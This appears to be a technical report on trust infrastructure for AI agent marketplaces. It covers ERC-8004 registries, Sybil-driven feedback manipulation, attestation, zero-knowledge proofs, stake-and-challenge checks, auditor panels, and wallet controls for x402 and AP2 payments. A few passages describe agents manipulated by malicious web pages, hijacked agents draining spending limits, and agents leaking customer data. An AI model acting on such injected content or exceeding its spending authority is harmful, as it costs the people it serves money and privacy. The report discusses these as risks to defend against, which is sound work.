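An owner who wants to list a translation agent first registers it with the Identity Registry, a contract that creates an NFT for the agent and gives it the next free number. An NFT is a unique token that ordinary wallets and marketplaces can already display and transfer. The agent's full identifier combines the blockchain, the registry's address and the token's number, so agent 22 on Ethereum is not automatically connected to agent 22 on Base.

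The token links to a registration file, which gives the agent's name and description, the address of its A2A Agent Card or MCP server, and any registrations on other blockchains. The owner may store the file on a web server or a file-sharing network, or encode all of it in the link, as the owners of 81% of the agents on BNB Smart Chain have done. An owner who keeps the file on an ordinary web server can rewrite it without leaving a trace on the blockchain. Like an Agent Card, the file contains claims that still need checking, as Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an earlier text of the standard, acknowledges.

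The registry also records a wallet for payments, initially the owner's address. To change it, the owner has to provide a signature from the new wallet, which stops people from claiming wallets they don't control.

After a job, the client can post a number to the Reputation Registry with up to two labels, such as "quality" or "uptime". The contract stores the number and the labels. A link to a longer report goes into the blockchain's event log, along with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any change to the report. People can find these in the log, but other smart contracts can't read them. If a client withdraws feedback, the contract marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the seller gave a refund.

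The contract returns the average of an agent's ratings from a list of reviewers that the buyer's software supplies. It has no official score for the agent, so the buyer's choice of reviewers matters a great deal.

The Validation Registry would also let validators check the work itself. The agent's owner names a validator and links to the job's inputs and outputs, and the validator posts a result. The validator might repeat the computation or check an attestation from a secure enclave.

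It is unclear whether this third registry is running. Xiong and colleagues found no copy on any of the three main blockchains up to 13 May 2026, and Base's *ERC-8004 Agent Registry* lists only the identity and reputation contracts. But by June, the *ERC-8004 Docs* from Quicknode, a company that sells access to blockchains, advertised addresses for all three registries on every chain it supports. An address would show at most that somebody has installed the contract. Before relying on the registry, a designer should look up the contract and check whether independent validators have answered any requests.

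The feedback rules in *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) changed considerably before the launch. The first draft required the selling agent to authorise each client to leave feedback, and kept ratings off the blockchain. The next version put scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the seller's signature. The contracts now in use accept feedback from almost anyone and allow numbers up to 10^38, positive or negative. Dropping the signature stopped sellers from blocking feedback from unhappy customers, but also let strangers rate agents they had never hired.

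Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Explorer* describes the standard as final since early 2026. Newer proposals build around it. According to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards*, Ethereum's repository added one draft in October for linking directory entries to blockchain identities and another for group decisions by agents.

### Buying somebody else's record

An ERC-8004 identity is an NFT, so its owner can sell it. The registry clears the payment wallet on transfer so that customers don't keep paying the seller, but the feedback stays attached to the agent's ID. The owner of a translation agent with 500 good ratings could therefore sell the identity to a stranger, who would inherit the ratings.

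Someone who buys an agent's ERC-8004 token may get its record of reviews without the software that earned them, because the token neither carries encrypted model weights nor has a wallet of its own. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes other token standards that provide one or the other. In the Ethereum Magicians forum's thread *ERC-8004*, an experienced NFT developer objected that even the same prompts don't guarantee the same results after a sale.

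A reputation service could start a new score after each transfer, since the blockchain records the date. This would catch open sales but miss private handovers of the signing key, sales of the company that holds the key, and changes of model under the same owner.

An agent's owner can abandon a bad record and register again. Buyers therefore have to be somewhat suspicious of any agent with no history, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

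### Most registrations are empty

Xiong and colleagues collected all registrations and feedback on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents. Their main results differ a lot between the three blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
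| Agents held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The study's summary calls the listed services "live", but its detailed analysis only required the file to declare a service. The number of agents that would answer a request is probably lower. In October, ASPERN's *independent evidence and risk intelligence for autonomous capital* reported that 683 of 2,579 agent hosts responded when contacted. Nobody has audited that figure, but it gives some idea of the gap between declaring a service and answering requests.

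On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never had a registration file. Most owners who added one later did so within a day, so an agent still without a file after a week will probably never get one. Most agents on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but 49,187 agents, nearly all on that chain, shared the same description of a trading agent.

One party can own thousands of agent identities without running the agents. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Other platforms hold their users' identity tokens in a shared contract. An investigator who looks up a token's owner may therefore find a platform instead of the agent's operator.

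Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, reached a similar conclusion with a smaller sample. They used Liu's *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026), which covers the first 10,000 such agents, with records up to 9 April. They checked each agent for five kinds of evidence beyond registration: descriptive data, a listed service, feedback, a registration on another chain and a transfer of ownership. Only 67 agents listed a service and 628 had feedback. Ten wallets held 51.4% of the agents, and a single reviewer wrote 65.8% of the feedback.

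Their share of agents with a service, 0.67%, is well below the 3% that Xiong and colleagues found for Ethereum. The sample probably explains much of the difference. More than 13,000 agents joined Ethereum's registry on launch day, so nearly all of the first 10,000 registered during the initial rush. The larger study includes the same agents as the smaller one, so the two shouldn't count as independent confirmations.

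Later counts show growth in entries but do not establish how many agents are real. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 386,665 identities on 26 blockchains on 3 August, but their totals for Ethereum and Base were lower than those of Xiong and colleagues from May. They took their data from a public registry interface, not directly from the blockchains. A large registry can evidently have hardly any working reputation system, since in their data BNB Smart Chain had 62% of identities but 2% of feedback, while Base had 10% of identities and 79% of feedback.

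### Four tests for a reputation score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that a score must meet to be trustworthy, and ERC-8004's feedback, as people now use it, meets none of them. The ratings in an average must measure the same thing on the same scale. A few hostile raters must not be able to move the score wherever they like. Each rating must come from a real interaction. Manipulating the score must cost more than the manipulator could gain.

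Even ratings with the same label use different scales. On Ethereum, ratings labelled "review" have a median of 4, but a quarter of them are 86 or higher, apparently because some reviewers mark out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 records contain revenue figures. The standard's designers deliberately allowed this variety because they wanted developers to be able to record anything from response times to profits.

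The plain average makes manipulation easy. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, one further rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

moves the mean to any target *t*. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that to zero, and the contract would accept it.

Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this trick, but an attacker could still post several perfect scores. For example, a translator with four ratings averaging 80 could reach a mean of 90 with four more ratings of 100. Among agents with ratings on a scale of 0 to 100, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect score to reach 90.

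Almost none of the feedback includes evidence of a real interaction. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of it came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of stablecoin transfer that x402 uses. Some of the others may have paid by card or tried a free service, so the figure doesn't prove that they made up their feedback, but a buyer can't tell whether they did.

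The contract does forbid an agent's owner and authorised operators from rating it. They can get round this by opening another wallet.

### How far to trust the Sybil flags

To find reviewers under common control, Xiong and colleagues traced where each reviewer's wallet got its first coins. Someone has to send these coins because a new wallet needs the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. When the coins of two or more reviewers traced back to the same account, the researchers flagged those reviewers as a group. They applied the same rule across blockchains.

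Cryptocurrency exchanges are an obvious source of error, because this rule would group together all the unrelated customers, possibly thousands, who withdrew their first coins from one exchange's account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts as funders but don't describe excluding exchanges. They also don't test the rule on reviewers known to be independent.

Excluding smart contracts can also hide coordinated reviewers. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets through a contract. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. Xiong and colleagues found these wallets by studying their behaviour separately.

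Shared control of reviewer wallets doesn't prove dishonesty. A monitoring service might test thousands of agents and post the results from several wallets. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of all the feedback there. Their usual score was 70, an unlikely choice for reviewers trying to inflate ratings. Among agents that also had unflagged feedback, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

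The percentages also represent very different numbers of wallets. Only 76 wallets on BNB Smart Chain had reviewed anything, so the 59.2% there is about 45 wallets.

Some evidence of automated feedback doesn't depend on tracing funding. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents had no registration file, so prospective customers couldn't use the registry to find out what these agents did or how to reach them. It seems unlikely that so many earned their ratings from satisfied clients. The flagged shares are rough estimates of common funding, and a stricter test might change them substantially, but buyers would still have little reason to rely on the scores.

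### The price of a false reputation

Xiong and colleagues report a median cost of manipulation of $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. Each figure is the transaction fee for one feedback record, which is enough to push the median agent's score above 90. Careful buyers would probably ignore an agent with a single review, though, and a more convincing reputation needs many reviews from different wallets.

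| Feedback records | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| 50 | $2.75 | $0.21 | $0.14 |
| 1,000 | $55 | $4.20 | $2.70 |

These sums leave out the cost of sending each new wallet its first coins, which adds at least a little to every review. Even so, a translator who charges $0.50 a leaflet could buy 50 false reviews on Base with the income from one job, and a rival could post 50 negative ones for the same price.

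Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of one record on Base with the payments that agents receive. Among agents whose payments they could identify, the median had received $0.70, or 259 times that cost. This comparison somewhat overstates the incentive to manipulate scores, because an attacker gains only the extra business that a better score brings, and the study didn't measure whether scores affect sales. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found that about 95% of agents on Ethereum had no reviewers by 9 June 2026, which suggests that few buyers there could have been using ratings to choose. Manipulation may therefore not yet be very profitable, even though it is cheap.

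### Repairing the scores

Some of the repairs that Xiong and colleagues propose would be fairly simple. The standard could define a test for whether an agent is live and hide agents that fail it. It could also give each label a unit and a permitted range, and replace the mean with a median so that a single extreme rating could not skew the score. An attacker needs about half of the records to control a median, but rated agents on Base average only 4.3 records each, so the attacker would still need very few.

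The registry could accept a rating only from a wallet that had paid the agent. A dishonest seller could still pay itself from other wallets and get most of the money back. If a marketplace took 2% of each $0.50 job, 50 false sales would cost $0.50 in commission, plus $0.14 to post the reviews on Base. The total of $0.64 is nearly five times the cost of posting the reviews alone, but still little more than the price of one job.

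Weighting reviews by the amount paid would work better against large frauds. At the same 2% commission, a seller who wanted to fake $10,000 of business would lose $200. Raising the commission would make fraud even more expensive, but honest translators would pay the higher rate too.

On Base, 770 feedback records came with a claimed proof of payment. The funding test flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as among records with no evidence. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the fact that nobody verifies the proofs. However, they also traced 669 of these records to real payments, so at least 612 of the 713 flagged records involved real payments. Either coordinated groups were paying for jobs, possibly from their own agents, or the funding test was flagging genuine customers, and verifying the payments wouldn't show which.

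It would also be hard for the registry to verify who received the money. Of those 669 payments, 668 went to one shared escrow contract, which pays sellers at addresses that don't match the wallets in the registry. The payment system would need to record the agent's identifier with each job before the registry could verify the recipients.

Public proofs of payment would reduce buyers' privacy, because an importer's competitors could see which suppliers it used and how often. The system would not cover free services or card payments. In the forum discussion of OB-David's analysis, one participant suggested letting clients prove that an interaction was genuine without revealing its content. OB-David liked the idea of verifiable interactions but worried that requiring them might drive away some of the few real participants.

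**Deposits.** A system could instead require reviewers to put down a deposit, which they would lose if someone successfully disputed their rating. Suppose each review required a $5 deposit for a month. An attacker posting one review from each of 50 wallets would need $250, but would get it all back if nobody disputed the ratings. At 5% annual interest, the attack would cost about $1. The deposit deters fraud only if somebody investigates and has the authority to take the money.

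Investigation can be mostly automatic for some computing jobs. A developer in the forum thread *ERC-8004* describes a system in which a worker locks up collateral and anyone can challenge the result. A smart contract then narrows the dispute to a single step of the computation and penalises the loser. This method can't settle a dispute over a translation. Honest customers might also avoid posting a bad review if the seller could put their $5 deposit at risk, and many buyers of a $0.50 translation wouldn't bother with a deposit.

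A registry could verify reviewers and limit the influence of each person or firm instead of each wallet. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping reviewers by their source of funds and capping each group's influence. This method uses public data. However, it would penalise customers of the same exchange, and an attacker could avoid the cap by funding each wallet from a different source.

Identity checks would be harder to evade, but they would have to cover agents' owners as well as reviewers, because mass registration takes more than one form. Shen and colleagues traced the 530,266 registrations they studied to 321,100 addresses, and found that some people open many wallets and register one agent with each, while others register many agents from one wallet. A limit on registrations per wallet stops only the people who reuse a wallet. A limit per verified owner could stop both groups, but someone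 would have to verify the owners. One approach would be to require proof that each owner is a separate human being, though this would suit companies badly.

Verification also creates a gatekeeper, because whoever keeps the list of approved reviewers can exclude people and may learn who is reviewing whom. A zero-knowledge proof could hide reviewers' names, but the list-keeper would still decide whom to admit.

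ERC-8004 already lets buyers choose who vets reviewers, because their software supplies the list of reviewers to count. In the translation marketplace, each trade association could confirm which wallets belong to its members. An importer's agent could then ignore all other feedback, disregard ratings from before the last transfer of ownership, count each member firm once and take the median. Fifty false reviews from unknown wallets would have no effect. An honest translator whose customers are all outside the associations would appear to have no record, so importers would need to give translators without a record a few small jobs so they could earn one.

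## Checking what an agent ran and whether its work is right

Even honest ratings describe only past jobs, and a buyer may want evidence about the current one. The buyer needs to check separately whether the seller ran the program it named, whether the output is right, and whether the program is safe. A translation agent may run the advertised model and still get a dosage wrong, or it may translate a leaflet perfectly while sending the importer's confidential text to a competitor.

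ERC-8004 includes a Validation Registry for recording the results of such checks, but someone still has to carry them out. No single method covers all three.

| Method | Did the stated program run? | Is the output right? | Is the program safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation from an enclave | Yes, if the hardware is sound and the buyer knows the code | No evidence | No evidence |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a model's output | Yes, for that output | No evidence | No evidence |
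| Repeating the work with a stake at risk | Yes, if somebody checks | No evidence | No evidence |
| Audit by a language model inside an enclave | Yes, if the live agent also runs in an enclave | No evidence | An opinion |
| Panel of auditors | No evidence | An opinion | An opinion on the reasoning they see |

For a fixed calculation, such as adding up invoices, evidence that the right program ran on the right data also shows that the answer is right. But no program defines the correct translation of a leaflet, so the buyer needs separate evidence that the translation is good.

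### Attestation from an enclave

When a program starts inside an enclave, the processor computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the hash of the program it expected. The enclave can also sign each output, which links each translation to the program that produced it. A smart contract can check these signatures too, so it could release payment only for signed work.

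Allen and colleagues call this method highly efficient, since nobody has to repeat the computation. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, however, Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025) tested giving each agent its own confidential virtual machine, a kind of enclave that holds a whole virtual computer. Each one took about 18 seconds to start, and the AMD processors they used allow only about 500 per server. Their own system, Omega, puts many agents inside one such machine and separates them there. In their tests, agents in Omega ran as fast as unprotected ones.

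An attestation covers only the parts the processor measured. Standard confidential virtual machines protect the main processor's memory but leave the graphics processor, where the language model usually runs, open to the cloud company. Omega adds a protected graphics processor and combines the hashes of the agent's code, its model and any add-ons into one identity. Many agents instead call a commercial model over the internet. An attestation of such an agent would cover the code that makes the call, but the provider could still replace the model that answers.

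The buyer also has to trust that the chip's manufacturer built it as promised and kept no copy of the signing key. Bodea and colleagues exclude from their guarantees both side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing, and physical attacks. Physical attacks are a bigger problem for a decentralised network than for a large cloud company, because a stranger who rents out a computer can open it up. Allen and colleagues therefore recommend enclaves only where users have some reason to trust whoever operates the hardware.

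Even a perfect attestation of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. A malicious web page could also manipulate an agent without changing its code, and the agent's attestation would still be valid.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

A seller can provide similar evidence without special hardware. It first publishes a commitment to its model, which fixes the model's parameters without revealing them, and another to the input. It then runs the model and computes a proof that the output came from that model and that input. The buyer or a smart contract checks the proof against the two commitments, which usually takes much less computation than rerunning the model.

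Developers have begun to use such proofs for financial decisions. Allen and colleagues describe a lending company, Qiro, that posts proofs of its credit-risk calculations so that investors can check them. In a demonstration by NovaNet, an agent ran a small model to decide whether to authorise a payment and recorded a fingerprint of the proof on a blockchain. Allen and colleagues think the method makes most sense when a model's output controls a valuable transaction.

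Producing the proof is the slow part, and Allen and colleagues say it takes orders of magnitude longer than running the model. If the factor were 1,000, a reply that normally takes two seconds would take over half an hour to prove. Proofs for long texts and large models take even longer. Most systems also replace the model's ordinary decimal arithmetic with rounded numbers to make the proof easier to produce, so it may cover a slightly different model from the one the seller normally runs.

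A faster alternative is to check only a sample. The seller commits to every intermediate value in the model's calculation, and the buyer picks one output value at random and traces it back to the input, checking the arithmetic at each layer. This adds only milliseconds. It works well against a seller who secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but researchers haven't yet made it secure against one who fabricates the intermediate values.

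### When the seller keeps its code secret

To interpret an attestation, the buyer has to know which program its hash belongs to. If the seller keeps its code secret, the buyer can tell only that some program ran without interference, and that program could have been written to steal the buyer's data.

The seller might try to solve this with a zero-knowledge proof about the code itself, showing, for instance, that it contacts only approved addresses. Allen and colleagues point out that the proof is about a file, and nothing ties that file to the agent now answering the buyer, so a seller could prove that one program is harmless and run another. They also note that a property such as "no unsafe dependencies" is very hard to express in the mathematical form that a proof requires.

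They describe a way around both problems, which uses a language model as the auditor:

1. The seller loads its secret code into an enclave that contains the auditing model.
2. The model looks for known vulnerabilities, unsafe dependencies and back doors, and gives the code a score.
3. The enclave signs the score together with the code's hash. The code never leaves the enclave.
4. The seller runs its agent in an enclave, which issues an attestation with the hash of the live program.
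5. The buyer checks that the two hashes match.

The buyer then has an assessment of the running program without having seen its code. Any change to the code changes the hash, so the seller needs a new audit after every update.

However, these audits depend on the auditing model's judgement. Allen and colleagues leave open how reliable they are, and whether a seller could write code that passes while hiding a back door. A seller might also repeat the audit until it got a good score and publish only that one, unless the system recorded every attempt. And reading an agent's code reveals little about the language model that makes its decisions. As *Toward Web 4.0* notes, developers can formally verify a simple rule-based bot against its specification, but they can't do the same for a model with 13 billion parameters using current proof systems.

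### Repeating the work with a stake at risk

Another approach, discussed in the ERC-8004 forum, uses collateral and challenges. A worker's result becomes final unless somebody repeats the job, gets a different answer and objects before a deadline.

To settle a dispute, the smart contract searches for the step where the two sides diverge, because it can't rerun the whole job. Both sides have already committed to a record of their computer's state after every step. They submit their state at the halfway point. If the two states match, the disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. The contract keeps halving the disputed section until one step is left, then runs that step itself and takes the stake of whoever was wrong. A job of a billion steps needs about 30 rounds.

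Blockchain services such as Arbitrum and Optimism already use this method for ordinary transactions. AI models are harder to check this way, partly because two honest computers can get slightly different results. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different graphics processors use different orders. Allen and colleagues describe two responses, Verde and TAO. Verde makes every machine calculate in the same order. TAO lets each machine work normally but sets a permitted margin of difference for each operation, and sometimes asks a committee to decide whether a result falls outside that margin.

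Challengers also need the original inputs. If an agent used a web page that has since changed, nobody can repeat its work unless the agent saved a copy. If the input was a confidential leaflet, the importer would have to show it to the challengers.

The method saves computation when nobody objects, because the network may need to run the job only once, but then nobody has checked the result. A challenger who repeats honest work wins nothing, so a network with little cheating would probably have to pay people to keep checking.

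### How large the stake must be

Suppose a worker gains *g* by cheating, is caught with probability *p*, and loses the stake *S* and gets nothing for the job when caught. Cheating has an expected value of

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*,

which is negative only if

*S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

If cheating gains $100 and the chance of detection is 10%, the stake must exceed $900 to make cheating unprofitable on average. At 50% it must exceed only $100, but at 1% it must exceed $9,900. Better detection can therefore greatly reduce the amount of money that must be locked up.

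The formula assumes that the worker cares only about its average profit and that one stake covers one job. A worker with a $900 stake that cheats on 20 such jobs at once, before anyone has checked the first, could gain $2,000 and lose only $900. The formula also assumes that the network never punishes honest workers. If the network wrongly took a $900 stake after 1% of honest jobs, an honest worker would lose an average of $9 per job.

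A stake deters cheating only if the person who could lose the money also decides whether to cheat. If a web page tricks an agent into misbehaving, nobody has weighed the gain from cheating against the loss of the stake, though the stake may still lead the operator to supervise the agent more carefully.

The formula is least useful for harms that nobody can price or detect. It depends on what the cheater gains, which may be far less than what the victim loses. An agent might sell a customer's medical records for $100, and forfeiting a $900 stake wouldn't undo the disclosure. A saboteur may want the harm itself, so no sum of money measures the gain. And if nobody can trace the leak to the agent, *p* approaches zero and the required stake grows without limit.

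### TRUST, a network of auditors

Judging a translation or an argument requires some kind of review. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a decentralised network of programs, language models and human experts that audits an agent's written reasoning as well as its answer. To show why the reasoning matters, the paper describes two models that score a 58-year-old patient's risk of stroke. Both reach the correct total of 2, so a check of the total would pass both. But one skips an age rule and infers high blood pressure from a kidney test, even though the notes state it directly.

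TRUST splits the reasoning into pieces on five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations, and records which pieces depend on others. It matches each piece to a type of auditor suited to its difficulty and draws a random panel of that type. Each auditor first posts a hash of its vote combined with a random number, and reveals the vote only after the others have posted their hashes, so nobody can copy another's vote. A piece passes if auditors holding about two-thirds of the panel's stake approve it. Auditors with larger stakes are more likely to be drawn for a panel, and their votes also carry more weight.

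The blockchain records the votes and verdicts, while the text stays encrypted elsewhere. Each auditor sees only its own pieces and some context. This protects the seller's secrets, but Huang and colleagues concede that auditors may miss an error spread over several pieces.

| Auditor | Share of pieces | Cost per check | Time | Assumed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 60–70% | $0.001–0.01 | Under 0.1 seconds | 0% |
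| Language model | 25–35% | $0.01–0.10 | 1–5 seconds | 5% |
| Human expert | 5–10% | $1–10 | Minutes to hours | 30% |

Huang and colleagues claim that TRUST gives correct results even if 30% of auditors are dishonest. That figure covers only the human auditors, because they assume that programs and language models never vote dishonestly.

The claim doesn't hold up well for the human auditors either. In the paper's own example, a panel of five needs four correct votes, 10% of auditors are dishonest and the honest ones err 30% of the time. The paper says that such a panel reaches the right verdict 84.7% of the time. But each auditor votes correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the paper's formula actually gives

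5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39.

The panel would therefore reject most good work. If 30% of auditors were dishonest and always voted wrongly, it would approve about 18% of good pieces and 20% of bad ones, so its verdict would be worthless. A larger panel wouldn't help, because the average auditor would be wrong slightly more often than right.

The experiments are more encouraging, though small. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the system, used 200 samples of reasoning whose correct steps were already known. The 2026 paper reports an accuracy of 72.4% for TRUST, 4–18% above the methods used for comparison. It also describes the network as resilient to 20% corruption, below the 30% in the theoretical claim.

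The 2026 paper also reports a test in which agents needed the network's approval before sensitive actions such as payments and file deletions. Harmful actions fell from 8.2% to 0.4%, while costs rose by 8.3% and the average delay by about a third of a second. The test compared these agents with agents that had no such check, so it is good evidence for checking before an agent acts, but it doesn't show that a decentralised panel works better than a checker run by one company.

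### Auditors that make the same mistakes

TRUST's calculations assume that auditors err independently. Suppose five language models each misjudge 5% of pieces, and approving a piece takes four votes. If their errors are independent, a faulty piece passes about 3 times in 100,000. If all five make the same mistakes, it passes 5% of the time, so the panel is no better than one model.

Real panels fall somewhere between these extremes, but often uncomfortably close to the second. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten language models as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. For *n* equally correlated judges, the number of independent judges that would give as much information is roughly

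*n* / (1 + 0.21(*n* − 1)).

For ten judges, this gives the equivalent of 3.5 independent ones, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report. At that correlation, a network could never reach the equivalent of five independent judges, however many it added.

A panel can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found the same problem in panels that evaluate other models' work, where redundant votes from weaker judges outweighed the best judge's vote.

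Huang and colleagues suggest choosing auditor models from different families because auditors' errors may be correlated. This should help somewhat, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlations between models with the same developer or basic design. But it also found stronger correlations between more accurate models, so a network that picked the best model from each company might still get judges that make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of automated judge and found that their errors were still correlated, including across suppliers.

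TRUST's payments could make the problem worse. The network counts a vote as correct when it agrees with the panel's verdict, so the only auditor to notice a shared mistake can lose part of its stake. TRUST partly corrects for this by including some test pieces with known answers.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples more systematically, first to measure each judge's accuracy and identify the mistakes judges share, and then to choose the voting method. Someone has to prepare those examples and keep them secret from the auditors, and whoever does so gains considerable influence over a supposedly decentralised network.

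### Checks for a fifty-cent translation

In the translation marketplace, most of these methods cost too much to use as routine checks. At TRUST's estimated prices, five language-model auditors would cost $0.05 to $0.50 per leaflet, even if each reviewed the whole text at once. One human expert would cost at least twice what the importer paid for the translation.

Reviewing one leaflet in twenty would reduce the cost of the language-model panel to between 0.25 and 2.5 cents per leaflet. If the panel caught half of the bad translations it reviewed, a cheating translator would have a 2.5% chance of being caught. Deterring a translator who gained $0.50 by cheating would then require a stake of more than $19.50 for every job still open to challenge. Even an honest translator with hundreds of open jobs would have to stake thousands of dollars.

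A company that ran the marketplace could use the same sampling and withhold payment from translators who cheated or close their accounts. If it hosted the agents itself, it would know which programs ran, and it could publish attestations for customers who didn't want to take its word. It would need public stakes and votes only if importers and translators refused to let one company judge disputes.

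The right check also depends on what the leaflet is about. Sampling is probably enough for a toy catalogue, but for a medicine, a program should compare every number with the original, and a pharmacist who reads Portuguese should approve the text before the importer prints it.

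## Limiting what an agent can spend and sign

The importer has to decide beforehand how much its purchasing agent can spend, whom it can pay and who can stop a payment. Checking the Portuguese translation doesn't protect the importer from losing money if the agent pays a fraudster, or pays an honest translator 1,000 times for the same leaflet.

### Ways to give an agent authority

The crudest way to let an agent spend money is to give it the key to a wallet. The agent can then move everything in the account, and so can anyone who steals the key or tricks the agent. The owner may keep a copy of the key but can't use it to block a transaction, only to try to move the remaining money first.

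With a custodial wallet, a company holds the key and signs when the agent asks. The company can refuse a payment, apply the owner's limits or suspend the agent, but it can also refuse the owner's own requests. Some newer wallets use technical means to keep the key from the agent. According to the blockchain company Autheo (2026), Coinbase's Agentic Wallets isolate keys in secure enclaves, let owners program spending limits and screen every transaction.

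A programmable account is a smart contract that holds money and checks each payment against rules. Alqithami traces such accounts to standards like ERC-4337, which separated the right to authorise a transaction from possession of a single key. The owner can keep a master key and give the agent a limited one. For example, the limited key might work only until Friday, and only for payments of up to $1 to twelve approved translators. The owner can cancel it without asking a company or the agent. However, a bug in the contract's code could allow payments that break the rules.

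An account can also require several signatures, such as two out of three. Alqithami describes this as a defence against the theft of a single key. If the agent holds one key, the importer's finance department another and an outside custodian the third, the agent can propose a payment but can't make it alone. This suits large payments better than fifty-cent ones, because a person who approves hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

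The account can delay transfers above a set threshold. It sends an alert and releases the money after, say, 24 hours unless the owner cancels. Somebody has to receive the alert and hold a key that can cancel the transfer. The threshold should also apply to the day's total, or the agent could avoid the delay by splitting $5,000 into many small transfers.

| Arrangement | What the agent can do alone | Who can overrule it |
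|---|---|---|
| Key handed over | Move everything in the account | Nobody; the owner can only try to move the money first |
| Custodial wallet | Pay within the company's settings | The company, usually at the owner's request |
| Programmable account | Pay within the rules for its key | The owner, by cancelling the key |
| Several signers | Propose a payment | The other signers, by refusing to sign |
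| Delay on large transfers | Make small payments and announce large ones | Whoever holds the cancelling key, until the delay ends |

An owner can combine these controls. The importer might use a limited key for routine orders, require a second signature above $50 and add a day's delay above $1,000. Whatever the arrangement, the issuer of a stablecoin can still freeze the tokens.

### What an x402 payment records

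Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, and Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-monitoring company TRM Labs, both describe how x402 works. For a fifty-cent translation, it goes as follows:

1. The purchasing agent requests the translation. The seller's server replies with the error code 402, the price and the address to pay.
2. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation that names the payer, the recipient and the amount. It also contains an expiry time and a one-time number, so that nobody can use it twice.
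3. The agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, usually a separate company, checks the signature, submits the transfer to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.
5. The stablecoin's contract moves the $0.50 and marks the authorisation as used. The server delivers the translation.

The facilitator can refuse to submit the payment, but it can't change the amount or the recipient, because the signature covers both. Since the facilitator submits the transfer, a programmable account's rules must cover signed authorisations as well as transactions the account sends itself.

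The blockchain then holds good evidence that someone with the wallet's key agreed to pay this sum to this address, but none of who the principal is, what they asked the agent to buy or whether they knew about the purchase. Hodge points out that no person reviews the payment between the agent's signature and the transfer, so the protocol has no step where a confirmation screen or a hold could go. The importer can still add a check to the wallet that runs before it signs.

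The Machine Payments Protocol, from Stripe and Tempo, requires consent less often. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* describes the protocol's "sessions", in which an agent authorises a spending limit once and then makes many tiny payments without a blockchain transaction for each. A session with a $20 limit saves fees, but a hijacked agent could spend all $20 before the blockchain showed the individual purchases.

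### Signed mandates

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to supply the missing evidence of consent. Hodge describes it as a framework for verifying that a user authorised an agent's purchases. It relies on mandates, which are statements with a cryptographic signature. The version that Google published in September 2025 has three:

- An Intent Mandate records what the user wants the agent to buy while they are away, with conditions such as a maximum price and an expiry date. The user signs it in advance.
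- A Cart Mandate records the exact items, the price and the seller. The seller signs it to commit to the offer, and a user who is present signs it to accept.
- A Payment Mandate goes to the bank or card network with the payment. It discloses that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

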